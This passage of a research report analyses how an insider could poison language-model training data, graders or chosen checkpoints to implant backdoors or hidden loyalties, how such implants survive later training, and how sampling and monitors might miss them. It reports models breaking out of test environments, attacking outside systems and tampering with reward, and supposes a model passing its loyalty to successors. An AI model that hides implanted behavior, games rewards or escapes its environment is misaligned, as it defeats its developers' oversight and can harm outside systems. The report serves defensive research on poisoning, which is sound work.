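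Rando and Tramèr concluded that the poisoned share of the data mattered more than the number of poisoned prompts the model saw, which is hard to reconcile with the SFT experiments. Their evidence was that two passes through the data with 3 percent poisoned gave a weaker backdoor than one pass with 5 percent. But the second pass only repeated the same prompts, and they never changed the size of the dataset, so the experiment cannot properly separate the effect of share from the effect of number.

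They also reported that SFT alone on their poisoned data produced no backdoor that worked on new topics. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, by contrast, a Llama 3.1 model learned from SFT alone to comply with harmful questions it had not seen before. The models and examples differed too much to say which result is more typical, so it would be unwise to assume that SFT backdoors stay confined to the subjects in the poisoned examples.

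The difference between 0.5 and 5 percent matters for annotators. An annotator who labels 1 percent of the pairs could corrupt the reward model, but in this experiment five such annotators would have had to act together to produce the general backdoor in the finished model. An employee who can edit the assembled file would need no accomplices and could change the prompts and responses as well as the labels.

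### Can anyone read the whole dataset?

The best argument against the insider's chances is that someone could, in principle, read everything. This is realistic for some datasets. At one minute per pair, ten people working eight hours a day would need about 42 working days for Olmo's preference data. They would need nearly two years for its SFT set. Developers are more likely to read a sample, and how well that works depends on the implant:

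- A random sample of 1,000 SFT examples would have about a 4 percent chance of including any of 90 poisoned ones.
- The same number of preference pairs would have a 36 percent chance of including one of 90.
- If someone had added the 60,237 conversations from the loyalty experiment to the SFT set, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 26 of them.

A reader who saw even one English question with a Welsh answer might wonder about it, and several conversations encouraging political violence would be hard to miss. Reading a sample of the data is therefore a reasonable check for a complicated loyalty of this kind, but a poor one for a simple backdoor in a large SFT set.

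A program can read every example. Lamerton and Roger report that automatic monitoring of their datasets reliably identified poisoned samples, even when these were rare. But the counts were tiny. In each test of 100 conversations, two clean ones got the highest concern rating, along with five poisoned ones when the poison was most common and one when it was rarest. At that rate, a monitor would flag about 45,000 clean examples in Olmo's SFT set, and someone would have to look through them to find 90 poisoned ones. Lamerton and Roger also cite other research in which the poisoned data looked innocuous, so monitoring might miss it.

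Preference data is harder to check than its size suggests, because a wrong label can look like an honest difference of opinion. Even the clean reward model with 7 billion weights disagreed with the annotators on about 27 percent of test pairs. If the same were true of all 42,500 comparisons, more than 11,000 would look wrong to the model, which is plenty to hide 212 poisoned ones. The harmful prompts would not stand out either, since developers collect such prompts on purpose to teach models to refuse. (The Welsh switch would be easier to spot, because one response in each poisoned pair would be in Welsh.)

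A small dataset gives an insider leverage over the model whether or not the developer reviews it. Small datasets are easier to review, but visibility is the insider's main problem only if the developer actually does so.

### Who edits the data, and how far one change travels

In SFT, as in mid-training, the people who run the programs that generate the data often have the most influence over it. Souly and colleagues note that developers also gather fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. They add that researchers have studied the feasibility of such infiltration much less than the feasibility of poisoning the public web.

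Sometimes very few people see an example. In the comparisons that Rando and Tramèr used, one annotator wrote each prompt and chose between the two responses. They suggest giving those jobs to different people. Anthropic's researchers had not tried this because they already had good results with one person doing both.

These datasets can outlast the models they were made for. Anthropic's researchers described their comparisons in 2022, and a year later Rando and Tramèr used them to train another company's models. For each model, they used the harmlessness comparisons for SFT, then to train the reward model, and then as a source of prompts for reinforcement learning. WildChat supplied both prompts for Olmo and the ordinary conversations in Lamerton and Roger's experiments. There seem to be no published figures on how often frontier laboratories reuse their private post-training data, but they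 have an obvious reason to, because human comparisons are expensive to collect.

When a dataset is reused, a single change to it can affect many models. If a company trains four sizes of model in each generation and keeps a dataset for three generations, one edit made at the start would reach 12 models. The company would probably add new data each time, but if the SFT results hold at that scale, the extra data would do little to dilute the poison. The later models would probably be larger, but size doesn't appear to protect against poisoning either. Engineers on the later projects may also check an old dataset less carefully because they assume somebody has already checked it.

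An implant is less likely to spread when developers use one model's answers to train another. A model with the Welsh switch would write normal English answers unless the prompts contained "blue lantern", so the new dataset would include few or no examples of the behavior. A broad loyalty might show up in more of the answers.

Each reuse also gives another team a chance to notice the edit. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers keep auditable records of what data they used and where it came from. If such records listed the datasets used to train each model, an investigator who found poisoned examples after a problem with one model could quickly identify the other models trained on them. Without such records, a company might delete the examples and still not know which of its existing models had been trained on them.

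## Can a behavior be implanted through reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning can implant a behavior, at least one the model already shows occasionally. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave models with up to 14 billion weights a backdoor by adding 200 altered tasks, without changing the grader. A behavior the model never shows by itself is much harder to teach this way, and no published experiment appears to have produced a secret loyalty through reinforcement learning alone. An insider also has less control than in SFT over where the behavior appears, because a reward meant for one situation can change the model's habits in others.

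### What an insider could change

An employee who wants the Welsh switch can write an example of it for SFT. Reinforcement learning has no place for such an example, because the model learns from scores on its own responses. The employee would have to change what the model is asked to do or how its responses are scored:

- A task is a prompt, often stored with the correct answer or a set of tests.
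- An environment is the software in which an agent works on a task, such as a simulated computer with files and tools. It determines what the agent can do and what counts as finishing.
- Grader code turns a result into a score, and may combine several scores into one.
- Written principles tell a grading model what a good response looks like. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own a model spec.

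Altering a task affects only the responses to that task, while editing a grader affects everything it scores. Changing a sentence in the principles can affect any conversation where the grading model applies that sentence.

### Why the behavior has to appear in training

Suppose an employee edits the grader for a set of mathematics problems. A correct answer still earns 1 point, but a response now earns a second point if it is in Welsh and the prompt contains "blue lantern". The model writes four responses to each prompt, all of them correct. Under Olmo's formula, the training signal is each score minus the group's average:

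| Prompt | Responses | Scores | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the phrase | Four in English | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| With the phrase | Four in English | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| With the phrase | One in Welsh, three in English | 2, 1, 1, 1 | +0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 |
| Without the phrase | One in Welsh, three in English | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The model learns something only in the third case, where the phrase is present and one response happens to be in Welsh. As the fourth case shows, the edit doesn't discourage Welsh when the phrase is absent. This is a weakness for the employee, because the scores don't teach the model to use Welsh only when the phrase is present.

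If *N* prompts contain the phrase, the model writes *G* responses to each, and each response has a probability *p* of being in Welsh, the expected number of groups with at least one Welsh response is

N × [1 − (1 − p)^G]

With 200 prompts and eight responses to each, about 114 of the 200 groups will include a Welsh response if the model answers in Welsh a tenth of the time. If it does so once in a thousand responses, between one and two groups will on average, and at one in a million, practically none will. The hard part is getting started, because once the model has learned a little, it answers in Welsh more often and learns more from later groups.

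The phrase must also occur in the prompts, and "blue lantern" would rarely appear in a mathematics set. An employee who could edit only the grader would need a cue that is already common in the tasks, and evaluators would be more likely to trigger such a cue by accident.

Guo and colleagues used a version of the formula that also divides the signal by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In the third case, the Welsh response would get a signal of +1.73 whether the bonus was a full point or a tenth of a point, because the scores are otherwise tied. Someone reviewing a grader therefore can't assume that a small term has a small effect.

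*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang et al., 2026) also found that implanting a behavior depends on what the model already does. In a model with 1.7 billion weights, poisoning 5 percent of the reward model's preference pairs had no meaningful effect by itself. It worked when 2 percent of the refusal examples in the SFT data (90 examples) were also poisoned, probably because a model trained on clean SFT data rarely produced harmful responses for the reward model to score highly.

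This may also explain why 5 percent was enough for Rando and Tramèr, whose SFT stage used the same poisoned comparisons as their reward model. One employee with access to both datasets could combine the two changes. A developer who tested each change separately might conclude that both were harmless, a mistake that Sanderson and colleagues call the "single-attacker illusion".

### Three kinds of feedback

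In 2025, before *AI Integrity*, Banerjee assessed how plausibly an attacker could use each kind of feedback to create a secret loyalty.

| Kind of feedback | What produces the score | What an insider could change | Banerjee's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | A reward model trained on people's comparisons | Comparisons, or the reward model | Low |
| AI feedback | A language model applying written principles | The principles, or the grading model | High |
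| Automatically checked tasks | A program | Tasks, environments or grader code | Low |

**Human feedback.** Banerjee argues that one attacker could not do enough of the labeling alone, and that recruiting anonymous annotators would be difficult and would leave a trail. The scale of contractor work supports the first point. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports 133 million exchanges over 11 months. The figure doesn't show how many of them produced ratings, but one person's share would be tiny. However, both reasons concern annotators, and Banerjee's "low" seems too reassuring for employees who can edit the assembled comparisons or replace the reward model.

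**AI feedback.** Written principles are better suited to implanting a loyalty than to implanting a fixed backdoor. Suppose an employee adds a sentence saying that good answers speak well of a certain language school. The grading model then applies that sentence to each conversation, including ones the employee never imagined. The model being trained probably mentions schools often enough, some more warmly than others, for the grader to have something to reward. A fixed backdoor such as answering English questions in Welsh gives the grader less to reward, because the model produces such answers much more rarely.

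The same sentence would be easy to catch, like an edit to the instructions for synthetic text. Disguising the edit would probably require first training the grading model to recognize it, which is a second act of tampering. Banerjee recommended that only the alignment team be able to change such a document, that several people approve each edit, and that many employees be able to read the document. Whether "high" is right depends largely on whether a company takes these precautions. It is also a judgment, since no published experiment appears to have secretly altered a grader's principles and measured the result.

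**Automatically checked tasks.** Banerjee suggested that an attacker could subvert the environments but was unsure exactly how. A program that compares an answer with the correct one seems to offer little opportunity to implant a loyalty. An experiment by Guo and colleagues the following year showed one way to implant a simpler behavior.

### A backdoor through automatically checked tasks

Guo and colleagues trained five open models with 3 billion to 14 billion weights on problems that a program could check. They had about 8,000 problems in mathematics, 13,000 in science and 10,000 in programming, and added 200 poisoned tasks to each set, or about 2 percent on average. They did not change the checking program, which still rewarded only correct answers. They designed the poisoned tasks so that a model that refused a harmful request would also miss the reward for the problem.

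The poisoned models gave harmful responses to between 60.5 and 76.3 percent of the triggered test prompts. Models trained only on the clean problems did so on 10.7 to 25.8 percent of the same prompts, so the trigger text alone does not explain the higher rate. Without the trigger, the poisoned models were about as safe as the clean models and about as good at the problems.

When Guo and colleagues sampled many responses from a model before the attack, some were already harmful, and training made those rare responses common. The attack depended on choosing tasks where this could happen. When they skipped the check that other models sometimes gave a response that was both harmful and correct, the success rate on one benchmark fell from 59 percent to about 9, compared with 2 percent for the original model.

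As in the pretraining and SFT experiments, the number of poisoned tasks mattered more than their share of the total. SFT required fewer poisoned samples, with about 50 examples matching the effect of 200 tasks. Human feedback was the hardest of the three methods to use, even when both the reward model and the training data were poisoned.

The reinforcement-learning backdoor had two advantages over the SFT one, according to a closer comparison on the smallest model:

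- It spread better to kinds of harm that were not in the poisoned data. On two tests of harmful agent actions and malicious code, the success rate averaged 81.9 percent, against 38.9 percent for 200 SFT examples.
- It did less damage to the model's safety without the trigger. The safety score fell from 33.6 to 32.1 percent, whereas SFT lowered it to 25.5, a drop that an ordinary safety test might reveal.

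These results suggest that "low" is an underestimate for simple backdoors. They don't contradict Banerjee's judgment about loyalties, because the attack removed a restraint that safety training had added and didn't make the model loyal to anyone. Guo and colleagues say that the method's trigger must be a long set of instructions, which is easier to detect than a short phrase, and that they have demonstrated the method only for bypassing safety training. The Welsh switch would need a different method. The largest model was far smaller than a frontier model, and the largest training set was about an eighth the size of Olmo's.

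### Where the goblins came from

Unplanned cases show that a reward can affect a model's behavior far beyond the situation it was meant for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains the best-documented case, in which several of the company's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent. The company didn't find this especially alarming, but the habit became much more noticeable after GPT-5.4. A second investigation found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot. That personality accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, which made mentions nearly 80 times as common per response as elsewhere.

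OpenAI had designed a reward to encourage the Nerdy style, and it unintentionally encouraged the creature words too. The company compared responses to the same task with and without these words, and found that the reward favored the responses with them in 76.2 percent of the datasets it examined.

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But during training, mentions rose by almost the same proportion without those instructions as with them. Some of the model's responses also ended up in later SFT data, where a search found many examples containing the words. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never had a Nerdy personality.

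This resembles the fourth case in the numerical example, in which the reward encourages a habit under one condition and doesn't discourage it under others. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a similar spread in February 2026, during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. Some prompts mentioned a reviewer, and the model began to write notes to "the reviewer" even on tasks that didn't mention one. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier checkpoint.

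An insider who wanted a hidden trigger would find this spread inconvenient, because each time the behavior appears without the trigger, someone might notice. The behavior spread little in the experiment with checked tasks, perhaps because those models had a strong habit of refusing that held when the trigger was absent. Models have no comparable habit of avoiding goblins. If the loyalty had no trigger, the language school would get favorable treatment in more conversations as the behavior spread, but evaluators would also see it in more of them.

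Training environments that reward a narrow fault can also change a model's general disposition. Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments in which it could get a high score by cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several public models, did not behave as badly. The experiment gives little evidence about whether an insider could choose the resulting disposition, since the researchers taught the model to cheat and the other misbehavior followed from that.

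### What colleagues would be able to see

Grader code is among the easier things to check at this stage, since someone would have to explain a line that looks for "blue lantern". But the code only shows how scores are calculated, and a reviewer still has to guess what the model will learn from them. OpenAI's staff could have read a description of the Nerdy reward without expecting goblins. If the grader is itself a model, a reviewer can't read its weights at all.

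Even a simple error in grader code can last a long time. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed that grader code had access to Mythos Preview's private reasoning in about 8 percent of training episodes. Anthropic tries to prevent this access because it could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. The same error had affected two earlier models. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that checking 100 random inputs to the graders would probably have revealed the error.

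A sample of 100 would almost certainly include at least one case of an error that affects 8 percent of episodes. It would have an 87 percent chance of including one of Guo and colleagues' 200 poisoned tasks, which made up 2 percent of the total. If those tasks were hidden among Olmo's prompts, the chance would be about 17 percent. Whoever reads the sample must also recognize the problem, which Redwood Research says would require telling them what to look for.

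Anthropic says that by spring 2026 it was building environments faster than its systems could vet them. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month, flagged more than 10 percent of them for problems including cheating and broken tasks, and required each repaired environment to pass a new review. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed automatic warnings, which left flawed environments in training. An insider who built or reviewed environments could therefore pass off a deliberate flaw as an ordinary mistake.

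Developers who buy environments from vendors also depend on people whose work they may never see. In a related failure, an outside company's evaluation environment was supposed to be isolated but had internet access, which Claude models used to break into real computer systems. Although that environment was built for testing models, a vendor's training environment could have a hidden fault of the same kind.

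The model's own outputs may be the best evidence of an implanted behavior. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a behavior only if the model produces it during training, and the model then produces it more and more often. Guo and colleagues' settings imply about 8,000 responses to the poisoned tasks over the run. A developer who kept such transcripts could search them, as OpenAI did once it knew which words to look for. If the developer doesn't know the trigger, a monitor would have to recognize the behavior itself.

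Anthropic uses automatic monitors for this. In a test, one main component flagged about 90 percent of known kinds of cheating often enough to count as a severe issue. But when a model could repeatedly rewrite the transcripts and see the monitor's reasoning after each round, about 40 percent of the cases the monitor had reliably caught before fell below that threshold. Anthropic considers this second test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train its models against the monitors. An employee who could consult the monitor freely would be closer to the test conditions, which is a reason to limit who has that access.

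A monitor that looks for cheating may also miss an implanted behavior, because it isn't designed to flag something like a correct answer in Welsh. Anthropic says it can't definitively rule out intentional corruption of its training data, and NDTV quotes the company as expecting backdoors from deliberate poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch".

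## How long must an implant last, and does later training remove it?

An implant has to last until the model reaches users, and then for as long as its author wants to exploit it. Later training removes some implants almost entirely and leaves others nearly untouched. The most important factor seems to be whether that training teaches the model to avoid the implanted behavior, though some results don't fit this pattern. No published test appears to cover a current frontier model.

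### What is still to come after each stage

The later an employee adds the Welsh switch, the less training it has to survive. The table adds up the running times the Olmo team reported for the remaining stages, counting preference tuning as 18 hours. The last column includes the 21 further days of reinforcement learning that followed the first release.

| Where the implant goes in | Training still to come | Time left before the first release | Time left before the later release |
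|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Mid-training, long-context extension, SFT, preference tuning, reinforcement learning | 10 days | 31 days |
| Mid-training | Long-context extension, SFT, preference tuning, reinforcement learning | 9 days | 30 days |
| Long-context extension | SFT, preference tuning, reinforcement learning | 8 days | 29 days |
| SFT | Preference tuning, reinforcement learning | 6 days | 27 days |
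| Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | 5 days | 26 days |
| Reinforcement learning | None | 0 days | 0 days |

These figures cover only computing time. Planning, evaluation and failed runs make the real interval longer. An employee who altered the corpus before pretraining would also have to wait for the 44.5-day pretraining run to finish, so nearly eight weeks would pass before release even if nothing went wrong.

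However, pretraining poison is spread through the training run. If 250 poisoned documents fall at random positions in Olmo's corpus, on average 1/251 of the text, or about 22 billion tokens, will remain after the last one. The model would therefore have trained on poison fairly recently when mid-training began.

The number of releases matters as well as the number of days. A company may build several releases on one base model. An implant added during pretraining could be present in all of them if it survived, whereas one added during a model's final reinforcement-learning run would be in that model only, and the employee would have to add it again to the next one.

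### The case for inserting late

Banerjee argued in May 2026 that a secret loyalty is most likely to succeed if someone inserts it at the end of training, because no later training can then erode it. In his example of a year-long run, a loyalty inserted in month nine has to survive the developer's legitimate training in months ten to twelve. He concludes that the attacker would also have to make the model resist modification, for example by having it pretend to have lost the loyalty.

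He qualifies his argument by noting that developers release frontier models in steps and keep training them after release, so an attacker can't count on training being over at any particular point. The zeros in the last row of the table therefore hold only until the next update.

The first part of the argument is sound, since an implant can't be weakened by training that never happens. The claim that an earlier implant needs a model that resists modification is less convincing for simple backdoors. Hu and colleagues did not train their models to protect a backdoor, but it still survived later training. A loyalty that has to adapt to each situation may be more fragile, but none of the experiments described below tested one.

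Inserting an implant late can also make it harder to teach. Souly and colleagues found that 20 poisoned examples could give Llama 3.1 a backdoor at the beginning of a fine-tuning run, but not at the end, after the model had trained on harmless instructions. At the end, 100 or more examples worked well, and fewer were needed if the harmless training beforehand was shorter. They have no good explanation for this, but it means that the last stage, where an implant has the least further training to survive, is not necessarily the easiest to poison.

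### What the 2024 experiments found

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to have backdoors, then tried to remove them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research program on hidden behaviors in AI models, says the backdoors could resist SFT, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (training on prompts designed to provoke bad behavior).

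Souly and colleagues report that backdoors resisted removal best in larger models and in models that reasoned privately before answering. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) was the most effective of the removal methods, especially on smaller models.

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Hubinger and colleagues had inserted the backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data. They doubted that a real attacker would have access at that stage. That doubt is reasonable for outsiders, but an employee who works on SFT data has almost exactly that access.

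Zhang and colleagues tested the earlier stage instead. They pretrained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 percent were poisoned. They then gave the models clean SFT and DPO and compared them with models that had never trained on poison. The results differed for the four behaviors they tried:

- Writing gibberish after a trigger survived, and affected up to 100 percent of responses.
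- Repeating the text of a private prompt after a trigger survived. Models with more than 1 billion weights leaked more this way than clean models did under a hand-written attack.
- A preference for certain products and false facts survived. This behavior had no trigger.
- Complying with harmful requests after a trigger did not measurably survive.

The team also tested gibberish with smaller amounts of poison, and the behavior still survived when only 0.001 percent of the pretraining data (about 1 million tokens) was poisoned.

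The failure of the fourth behavior may not contradict *Sleeper Agents*, because it is unclear whether post-training removed the backdoor or the models never properly learned it. The poison had some effect, since the models' answers to harmful requests were often incoherent when the trigger was present. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which trained on only about 5 percent of the data in a full run, may have been too weak to learn to answer such requests coherently. They also couldn't measure the backdoor's success rate before SFT, because a base model can't yet hold a conversation.

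### An implant that survived and one that did not

Two studies from 2026 followed backdoors through several later stages and reached nearly opposite results. Hu and colleagues pretrained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, with at most 0.1 percent of them poisoned. Each model then went through clean SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning to become an agent that works at a computer's command line. The implanted behavior was to run an attacker's command. The team used two types of trigger (called A and B here) and trained three copies of each model at the highest poisoning rate. These are the average results for the models with 4 billion weights:

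| Trigger type and measure | After SFT | After preference tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, success in at least one of 32 attempts | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| A, success in a single attempt | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| B, success in at least one of 32 attempts | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| B, success in a single attempt | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

With type A, the later stages made almost no difference. With type B, reinforcement learning cut the 32-attempt rate by about a quarter, and by more than 40 percent in the two smaller sizes. This could be chance, because the three copies of the largest model ended with rates between 3.8 and 20.0 percent.

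The two measures answer different questions. An attacker whose trigger comes up many times may need only one success, while the single-attempt rate is closer to what happens in one conversation. If every prompt had the same chance *p* of success on each attempt, the share of prompts with at least one success in 32 attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)^32

For type B's final rate of 1.8 percent, this gives 44 percent. The actual figure was 10.5 percent, so the behavior must have been concentrated in a small group of prompts and rare or absent in the rest.

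Hu and colleagues report that the attack gets stronger as models grow, and suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. With type A, the final 32-attempt rates were 13.1, 51.9 and 92.7 percent from the smallest model to the largest. But most of that difference was already there after SFT, when the rates were 14.2, 55.9 and 92.0 percent, so the evidence that larger models lost less of the behavior afterwards is weak.

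Ordinary testing would not have exposed the backdoor during these stages. On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06 percent of samples, and they scored about as well as clean models on capability tests. Clean models never produced the command, with or without the trigger.

The clean training was short by commercial standards. It used about 144,000 SFT examples, 9,369 preference pairs and 200 reinforcement-learning tasks. Olmo's sets were roughly 16, 21 and 500 times larger, respectively. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the three stages took about 17 hours, compared with four and a half days of pretraining. A backdoor that survived this training might not survive several weeks of reinforcement learning on varied tasks.

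Sanderson and colleagues started by planting a backdoor through the SFT data. They fine-tuned four models, with 1.7 billion to 8 billion weights, on 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which taught the models to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of these refusal examples (2 percent) made the model comply with more than 90 percent of harmful requests when the trigger was present and almost none when it was absent.

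Clean preference training, with either DPO or reinforcement learning from a reward model, then cut the triggered rate to near zero. The team tested reinforcement learning against the 90 poisoned examples. It tested DPO against about 22 poisoned examples on all four models, and against up to 180 on the smallest model.

Poisoning both stages was much more effective. On the smallest model, poisoning only the SFT data achieved nothing after clean DPO, and poisoning only the preference data, at 1.5 percent of pairs, achieved 92.8 percent. Poisoning 0.5 percent of the refusals and 1 percent of the preference pairs achieved 100 percent. Sanderson and colleagues describe this as splitting a fixed budget, but the percentages refer to different datasets, so the number of poisoned examples differed.

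The later stage had more effect. Poisoning 2 percent of the SFT refusals but only 0.5 percent of the preference pairs gave a success rate of 60.8 percent. In another test, each stage had a different trigger, and the model mostly followed the later stage's trigger when both were present. These results support Banerjee's view that inserting an implant late is an advantage, at least when comparing SFT with preference tuning.

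Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training had deactivated the SFT backdoor without eliminating it. Their two-stage results don't quite show this, because those runs replaced the clean preference data with poisoned data. A more relevant experiment trained the Llama model in three stages, with poisoned SFT data, clean DPO, and then reinforcement learning using a poisoned reward model. The backdoor did not return in the last stage, so the clean DPO seems to have removed it well enough that a later accomplice could not revive it. By contrast, a backdoor inserted during DPO lasted into reinforcement learning with the poisoned reward model.

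### Does training remove only what it contradicts?

The two studies' results may differ because of what the later training taught. Sanderson and colleagues' preference data taught the models to refuse harmful requests, which is the opposite of the implanted behavior. Hu and colleagues' post-training taught the models to work at a command line and refuse harmful requests, but it apparently contained nothing about the attacker's command. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training can teach an agent to follow instructions without correcting what it learned from the poison.

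Souly and colleagues ran three experiments that help test whether later training removes a backdoor. In the first, they took two GPT-3.5 Turbo models that switched from English to German after a trigger, and trained them on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30 percent. In the second, 2,000 such examples reduced the success rate of a similar backdoor in Pythia almost to zero. In the third, they gave Llama 3.1 a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests, then trained it only on harmless instructions. The success rate fell to near zero after about 100,000 examples, however many poisoned examples the model had seen.

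| Experiment | Implanted behavior | Did later training oppose it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish, repeated prompts, biased beliefs | No | Survived |
| Zhang and colleagues | Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable effect left |
| Hu and colleagues | Running a command | No | Survived |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Complying with harmful requests | Yes | Near zero |
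| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Switching to German | Yes | Below 30% |
| Souly and colleagues, Pythia | Switching to German | Yes | Near zero |
| Souly and colleagues, Llama 3.1 | Complying with harmful requests | No | Near zero |
| *Sleeper Agents* | Two kinds of backdoor | Yes | Survived, especially in larger models |

The explanation fits six of the eight results, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because several of those results led to the explanation.

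The Llama result is the clearest evidence that training can also remove a behavior that none of the training examples mention. Removal took about a thousand times as many examples as in the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment, although the models and behaviors were too different for an exact comparison. Further pretraining on clean text also weakened the German switch that the team added near the end of Pythia's run. The switch's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training, so each tenfold increase would lower it by about the same number of percentage points. The team measured this over only about 2 billion tokens, and the trend may not hold over a run as long as Olmo's mid-training, which was about 50 times longer.

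A backdoor's high success rate when it is inserted is a poor guide to how long it will last. Souly and colleagues produced three versions of the German switch with different mixtures of poisoned and clean data. All three worked almost perfectly at first, but they weakened at different speeds under the same clean training, and one that initially weakened faster than another was later the stronger of the two.

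*Sleeper Agents* is an exception in the other direction, because the unwanted behavior survived training aimed at removing it. The size of the models, their private reasoning, or the large amount of poisoned data may explain this. But the amount of poisoned data can't fully explain survival, because Zhang and colleagues used the same share for all four behaviors and only one failed to persist.

The explanation also depends on what counts as opposing a behavior. In a loose sense, every coherent answer in an SFT set opposes a backdoor that produces gibberish, yet that backdoor survived. It may have survived because the model already wrote coherent text without the trigger, so training on more of it had little to correct. Refusing harmful requests, by contrast, is new to a base model, so safety training has to change the weights substantially to teach it.

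This could happen even in a model that already refuses such requests. DPO's loss depends only on how far training has changed each response's probability, so every pair starts with the same loss, −log(1/2) or about 0.69. Training therefore pushes the model toward the refusal even if it already refused reliably. If that push extends to prompts with the trigger, it could override the backdoor. This mechanism is plausible, but none of these studies tested it directly, and it doesn't explain why reinforcement learning with a clean reward model had the same effect.

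The order of the data matters too. Sanderson and colleagues' SFT set contained about 4,400 clean refusals alongside the 90 poisoned examples, and the backdoor still worked. A model that sees both together can learn to refuse except when the trigger is present. The later preference data contained refusals but no poisoned examples.

On this account, ordinary post-training would probably do little to the Welsh switch, because developers rarely need to teach a model not to answer English questions in Welsh. If they added examples of answering in the user's language, the switch might fade quickly, even if nobody knew it was there. Training on balanced recommendations would be more likely to weaken a loyalty to one language school, but the loyalty might survive in situations that the new examples didn't resemble.

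If a developer tests only the implants that training is likely to remove, the results won't show whether post-training removes others. Experiments often use compliance with harmful requests because it is dangerous and easy to score, but it is also the behavior that safety training opposes most directly. These experiments may therefore make later training look like a better defense than it would be against a narrow change to an agent's actions.

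### What a successor model inherits

When a company updates a released model by training the same weights further, an implant faces the same test as before. Suppose it has a chance *s* of surviving each update. Its chance of surviving *k* updates is then

s^k

If an implant has an 80 percent chance of surviving each update, it has about a 51 percent chance of lasting through three, compared with about 13 percent if its chance of surviving each update is 50 percent. These figures assume that the updates are independent, which is probably wrong. A company tends to reuse its training methods, so an implant that survives the first update may well survive the next few for the same reason.

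A successor trained from new random weights doesn't inherit an implant directly. The behavior has to pass through something the company reuses, such as a dataset, a grader or text the old model wrote. The goblin behavior in OpenAI's models spread this way unintentionally, through later SFT data.

A narrow backdoor would rarely appear in the old model's text, so reusing the poisoned data is a more reliable way to pass it to a new model. The new model would learn the backdoor from that data even if the old model had lost it.

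Banerjee is most concerned about a model that deliberately passes on its loyalty. He argues that once AI systems can train their own successors, a secretly loyal one could instill the same loyalty in every generation without further help from the attacker. He expects attackers to wait for that ability before they try to instill a loyalty. The loyalty would then only have to last long enough for the model to work on its successor.

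No published experiment appears to show a model passing an implant on to its successor. A backdoor that survives training would not be enough. The Welsh switch gives a model no reason to put Welsh into its successor, whereas a model loyal to the language school might infer that a loyal successor would help the school. The model would also need to influence the right data or graders, succeed at a task that is uncertain even for skilled researchers, and avoid being noticed by the people and other models working on the project. Today, an employee who wanted to influence several generations of models could more easily keep the job and make the change again.

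## What can an insider do when the final checkpoint is chosen?

When training is over, an insider can push for one candidate model over another, edit the weights of the one the company picks, or swap in a different model. Pushing for a candidate adds no new behavior, but it can lead the company to release a model with an implant when a clean one was available. Editing and swapping can add a behavior directly, and no training follows that could remove it.

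### Selection, alteration and replacement

A researcher who runs evaluations can affect which candidate checkpoint the company picks (selection) without write access to the weights. An engineer who manages storage may be able to change the chosen weights (alteration) or swap in another model's weights (replacement) without a say in the choice.

Selection matters because an implant may work in some candidates and not in others. Suppose someone has put the Welsh switch into the SFT data, the company trains *k* candidates on that data, and the switch survives in each with probability *s*. A colleague who knows nothing about it will pick a candidate that has the switch with probability *s*. An insider who knows which candidates have it and controls the choice will get one with probability

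1 − (1 − s)^k

If *s* is 30 percent and there are five candidates, the insider's chance is about 83 percent. The formula overstates the advantage because candidates usually share a base model and most of their data, so the switch is likely to survive in all of them or none. Still, near-identical runs can differ, as the copies of Hu and colleagues' largest model did.

The checkpoint the insider favors also has to look good enough to release. That may not be hard if the candidates score within a point or two of one another, since colleagues can then honestly disagree about which is best.

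An insider can alter or replace the final checkpoint without having implanted anything earlier. Replacement is more flexible because the insider can train the substitute separately, by any method, without having to get poisoned data into the company's own training run. According to Forethought's research note *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), AI companies probably do not reliably prevent such replacements, which may be the easiest route to a secretly loyal model.

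| Act | Change to the weights | Source of the behavior | Do the release tests cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | None | An earlier stage | Yes |
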